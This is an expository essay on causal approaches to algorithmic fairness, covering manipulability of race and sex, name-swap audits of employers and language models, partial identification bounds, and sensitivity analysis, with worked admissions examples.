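The statisticians Donald Rubin and Paul Holland coined the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which Holland defended in a 1986 paper. In their view, something counts as a cause only if an experimenter could give it to some people and withhold it from others. A school can assign tutoring to a pupil but can't assign a race, so it isn't clear what it would mean to ask what mark the pupil would have received if they were of a different race.

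Judea Pearl, who developed structural causal models, replies that something can be a cause even if experimenters cannot manipulate it. For example, the moon causes tides, although nobody can move it.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, raise a deeper objection, arguing that changing sex or race alone isn't a coherent intervention, even in the imagination. Using a causal graph means assuming modularity, the idea that one mechanism can be changed while all the others stay the same. Suppose a graph has an arrow from being Catholic to attending Mass on Sunday. Under modularity, we could send all Catholics to synagogue on Saturday instead, and being Catholic would keep its meaning and its other effects. But attending Mass is part of what being Catholic is, not a separate effect of it. They call this a constitutive relation. Hydrogen is related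 to water in the same way, since a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom is no longer water.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the same is true of sex. The usual graph of the Berkeley admissions data treats the choice of department as an effect of sex. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to study mathematics is part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. They compare sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is being irrational or unkind, but isn't discriminating in the usual sense, because earlobes have no wider social meaning. They think sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social patterns that the graph treats as effects separate from sex.

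If they are right, the distinction between direct and indirect effects, on which path-specific fairness depends, loses much of its moral importance. The objection seems strongest against imagined changes to a whole society, such as a world in which equal numbers of men and women study mathematics. A college that asks about one applicant only has to imagine a smaller change. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing Catholicism. Similarly, changing one applicant's sex wouldn't alter what mathematics means to everyone else. But the college still has to decide which of the applicant's other characteristics would change too.

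### Changing the name on an application

Greiner and Rubin (2011) avoid the need to change anyone's race by studying how decision-makers perceive it. An experimenter can change that perception, for example by changing the name on an application. In the best-known experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026).

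Researchers now run this test on language models, which some employers use to grade or summarise résumés. A model is easier to test than an employer because a researcher can submit the same résumé under two names and see both decisions, without the first submission affecting the second.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* covers fourteen models, only one of which favoured white-sounding names. The racial gap changed direction between the 2023 and 2024 generations of models, perhaps because developers changed how they trained them. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviews other audits. In one, which used 42 prompt templates, names associated with Black women received the least favourable advice. In another, which used 750,000 prompts about hiring and salaries, the models favoured white women's names. Vohra and Ravikiran then ran a preregistered replication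 in hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Asking for a ranking instead of a rating changed the results about as much as changing the names did. One model's answers to one kind of prompt are therefore poor evidence about language models in general.

An average can also hide unequal treatment. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly a million résumé summaries written by four models. The facts in the summaries hardly changed with the applicant's name, but the evaluative wording did, mostly in extreme cases. In a hiring simulation, this made decisions less stable without consistently harming one group. An audit that compares group averages could pass such a program, even though some applicants would get a different result under another name.

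A name test shows whether a cue changes the decision when the rest of the file stays the same. It can therefore detect a direct effect of race, but not every violation of counterfactual fairness, because an applicant of another race might have gone to a different school and had a different résumé. It can also miss other cues. Some language models make racist decisions based on dialect alone, and résumés without names can still reveal who wrote them, according to research cited in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*

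The test doesn't measure outcomes. The applicants on fictitious résumés don't exist, so the researcher can't compare their pay or promotion afterwards. Changing the name on a medical file may reveal whether a program recommends surgery equally often under each name, but not who survives. To test outcomes for real employees, an experimenter would have to change how managers, colleagues and landlords perceive them over a period of years.

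### What else changes with race

Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a bundle of components, or "sticks", such as skin colour, dialect and neighbourhood, and propose studying the effect of each separately. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, object that this approach and the perception approach each replace race with something else. They want to keep race itself as a cause.

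They compare race with colour. A bird that pecks at anything red will peck at a crimson object. The object's redness and its crimson shade both explain the peck, at different levels of detail, and nobody can change the redness without changing the shade. In the same way, race can cause worse treatment even though changing it means changing some of the features that make it up. Researchers have to list those features. If the list includes attending Howard University, a historically Black university, then an experiment that changes only a person's name changes only part of their race. Researchers with different lists can reach different verdicts, but readers can trace the disagreement to the lists.

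Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, shows that one experiment can measure several effects of race. Suppose a prosecutor reads files that state an arrestee's race and the place of arrest. In an invented version with numbers, the prosecutor files charges in 60% of cases from a poor, mostly Black neighbourhood and 40% from a rich, mostly white one, whatever the arrestee's race. If the files differ only in race, race has no effect. But suppose 80% of Black arrestees and 20% of white ones come from the poor neighbourhood. If the files reflect this, the prosecutor charges

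Black arrestees: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%  
white arrestees: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

Leavitt calls the effect of zero the all-else-equal effect and the effect of 12 points the within-race effect. Both are causal because they compare how the same prosecutor would respond to different files. Leavitt also reanalysed an experiment on Hispanic voters and found no preference for a Hispanic candidate using the all-else-equal effect, but a clear preference using the within-race effect.

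This choice resembles the choice of whether to forbid only direct effects or indirect ones too. It depends on which differences between the files people consider part of race, so more data can't settle it.

### Two explanations of the same admissions records

Even if everyone agrees on what changing race means, the records may not reveal its effect. Suppose a college admits everyone with a high test score, which 70% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 have. Two explanations fit these figures:

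- **Race affects scores.** Group 1 gets fewer opportunities, which lowers its share of high scores by 30 percentage points.
- **Only region affects scores.** In cities, 80% of applicants score high whatever their race, and in the countryside 30% do. For historical reasons, 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 were born in cities.

The second explanation gives 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% for group 0 and 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40% for group 1, as in the records. If race affects scores, the college's rule is counterfactually unfair, because many applicants it rejects from group 1 would have been admitted had they been in group 0. If only region affects scores, changing an applicant's race would change neither the score nor the decision, so the same rule is counterfactually fair. Region is then an unmeasured confounder that accounts for the association between race and scores.

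The college could start recording where applicants were born. If the gap disappeared within each region, that would fit the second explanation. But it would also disappear if discrimination had kept group 1 out of the cities. Region would then be a path through which race lowers scores, and the rule would be unfair again. The college would need historical evidence to decide between these accounts.

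Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) faced this problem with COMPAS, the risk score for defendants, in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*. Black defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. The researchers used an algorithm and some assumptions of their own to infer a causal graph from the records, and found no causal path from race to the score. According to that graph, COMPAS is counterfactually fair, and the whole gap comes from hidden common causes, perhaps including where people live. Rho and colleagues still consider the gap unfair. Anyone who thinks that police arrest some people because they are Black would add an arrow from race to criminal record, and could then conclude that COMPAS isn't counterfactually fair.

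### How much the records can rule out

Suppose the college is sure that no hidden factor confounds race and scores. It now knows that race lowers group 1's share of high scores by 30 points, but not what would have happened to any particular applicant. There are four types of applicant, and the records allow different mixtures of them:

| Type of applicant | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| High score in either group | 40% | 10% |
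| High score only in group 0 | 30% | 60% |
| High score only in group 1 | 0% | 30% |
| Low score in either group | 30% | 0% |

In both mixtures, 70% of applicants would score high as members of group 0 and 40% as members of group 1. The college rejects the 60% of group 1 who would score high only in group 0 or in neither group. Half of these rejected applicants would have got in as members of group 0 with mixture A, and all of them would have with mixture B. The records therefore give bounds of 50% and 100% on the chance that a rejected member of group 1 would have got in as a member of group 0. These bounds are narrow enough to show that the rule is unfair.

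Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019) prove in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm* that, in graphs without hidden confounders, this uncertainty arises when the criterion compares people with the same value of a mediator, a characteristic such as a test score that the attribute affects and that in turn affects the decision. Plecko and Bareinboim likewise prove in *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) that when the attribute acts through mediators, no amount of ordinary data can determine the quantities behind counterfactual fairness, even if the graph is correct and nothing is hidden.

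If a decision-maker tolerates an effect of up to 5 percentage points, a policy is fair when the bounds on its effect lie within that limit and unfair when they lie entirely outside it. Otherwise, its fairness is undetermined. Wu, Zhang and Wu trained a classifier to stay within the limit even in the worst case. When predicting people's incomes, with sex as the sensitive attribute, it was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 77.2% for an unconstrained classifier and 66.9% for one that used only characteristics unaffected by sex. A method that assumed additive noise, as one of the opioid studies did, was right 73.9% of the time but failed the fairness test.

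*PC-Fairness* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the bounds to path-specific effects and allows for hidden confounders. Its algorithm solves a linear program to find the smallest and largest effects among all mixtures of types that fit the records. These bounds are the tightest possible for a given graph.

Even the tightest possible bounds can be too wide to be useful. In simulated data with a hidden confounder, the effect for one set of people was 15 percentage points, and the bounds ran from −45 to 55. All four intervals in that test were 100 points wide, the same width you would get from knowing these people's actual chance of a positive decision and nothing about their counterfactual chance. In the college example, allowing any hidden confounder would widen the bounds for rejected applicants in group 1 from 50–100% to 0–100%.

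The same method did much better without hidden confounders. For one path-specific effect of 17.9 points, it gave bounds of 17.7 and 18.4. For eight groups of people in real income records, with a tolerance of 10 points, its bounds imply that four were treated unfairly and one fairly, but are inconclusive for the other three.

In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022), Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic point out that methods for path-specific effects generally need a causal model with independent background factors. They find that the conditions that would guarantee this independence do not hold in well-known experiments on income records, including the one in which Nabi and Shpitser gave up ten percentage points of accuracy. Nabi and Shpitser may therefore have removed something other than the unfair effect they were targeting.

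### Testing how wrong the model could be

If any hidden factor is possible, the bounds are often too wide to use, and if none is, the results may be wrong. Sensitivity analysis looks for a middle way by asking how strong a hidden factor would have to be to make a policy unacceptably unfair. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, do this for predictions of law students' grades:

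1. Fit a causal model in which race affects earlier grades and test scores, and the background factors behind grades and scores are independent.
2. Train a predictor that uses only the estimated background factors, which makes it counterfactually fair if the model is right.
3. Fit a second model in which the background factors have a correlation of p, for instance because a hidden trait raises both grades and scores.
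4. Use the second model to calculate each student's grades and scores with a different race.
5. Give these to the predictor, and measure how much its predictions change.
6. Repeat with other values of p, and ask experts which values are plausible.

The unfairness score jumped as p moved away from zero, rose slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and increased again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that errors in the model caused the initial jump and that numerical problems caused the increase near 1. They found a similar pattern when they used job satisfaction to predict the health of staff in the UK's National Health Service.

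At every level of confounding in both datasets, the supposedly fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than a predictor that used race and one that left race out. These scores don't show which predictor treats people more fairly, because they measure different things. For the fair predictor, the score is the squared change in its predictions when race changes. For the other two, it is the squared difference between their predictions and the fair predictor's. A predictor could differ a great deal from the fair one without being very sensitive to race.

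The test also covers only some of the ways a model can be wrong. It allows for hidden factors that link grades with test scores, but not for ones that link race with either, such as region in the college example. It also still assumes additive noise, which rules out the possibility that changing race would raise some students' scores and lower those of others with the same record. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) bounds direct, indirect and spurious effects when hidden confounders may exist. Any such method still requires someone to judge how much confounding is plausible.

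### What each kind of fairness has to know

The two kinds of fairness depend on different causal knowledge, and experiments can supply more of it for one than for the other.

| Criterion | Needs to know how the attribute affects covariates | Needs to know how actions affect outcomes | Can an experiment on actions supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the attribute out | No | No | Nothing to supply |
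| Counterfactual fairness of decisions | Yes, for each person | No | No |
| Equal average outcomes for groups | No | Yes, in each group | Yes |
| Equal outcomes for a person and their counterfactual self | Yes, for each person | Yes, in each group | Only the effect of actions |
| Equal chances at equal benefit | No | Yes, on average for similar people | Yes |
| Principal fairness | No | Yes, with and without the action for the same person | No |

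Counterfactual fairness of decisions seems to require less causal knowledge, since it doesn't depend on what happens after a decision. A school can satisfy it without knowing whether tutoring works, although it needs to know this to choose a good policy. But unless it allocates tutoring by lottery, the school must know how each pupil's score depends on their group, which nobody can observe or randomise.

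To equalize average outcomes, the school can run an experiment. It picks pupils at random from each group and tutors a random half of them. Because tutoring is assigned at random, hidden differences between pupils don't bias the result. The school can then estimate each group's pass rate with and without tutoring, and use these four numbers to work out what share of each group to tutor so that pass rates are equal. It doesn't need to know why group 1 passes less often, or what a pupil in group 1 would have been like in group 0.

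The experiment can't show whether group membership causes the remaining gap. If group 1 passes less often only because more of its pupils live in the countryside, a policy that equalises the groups compensates for region, but imprecisely, since it may help city pupils in group 1 and leave out rural pupils in group 0. A school that wants to remove only the effect of group membership therefore faces the same uncertainty about causes as the college.

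Experiments also have to be large, because the policy depends on how much the groups' benefits differ, not just on whether tutoring helps. Suppose the school tests 800 pupils, 400 from each group, and the true difference in benefit is 10 percentage points, as in the opening example. The estimate of that difference would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, so the school would detect it at the usual significance threshold only about a third of the time. It would need about 2,600 pupils to detect it four times out of five, and more if it wanted separate estimates for pupils with different scores.
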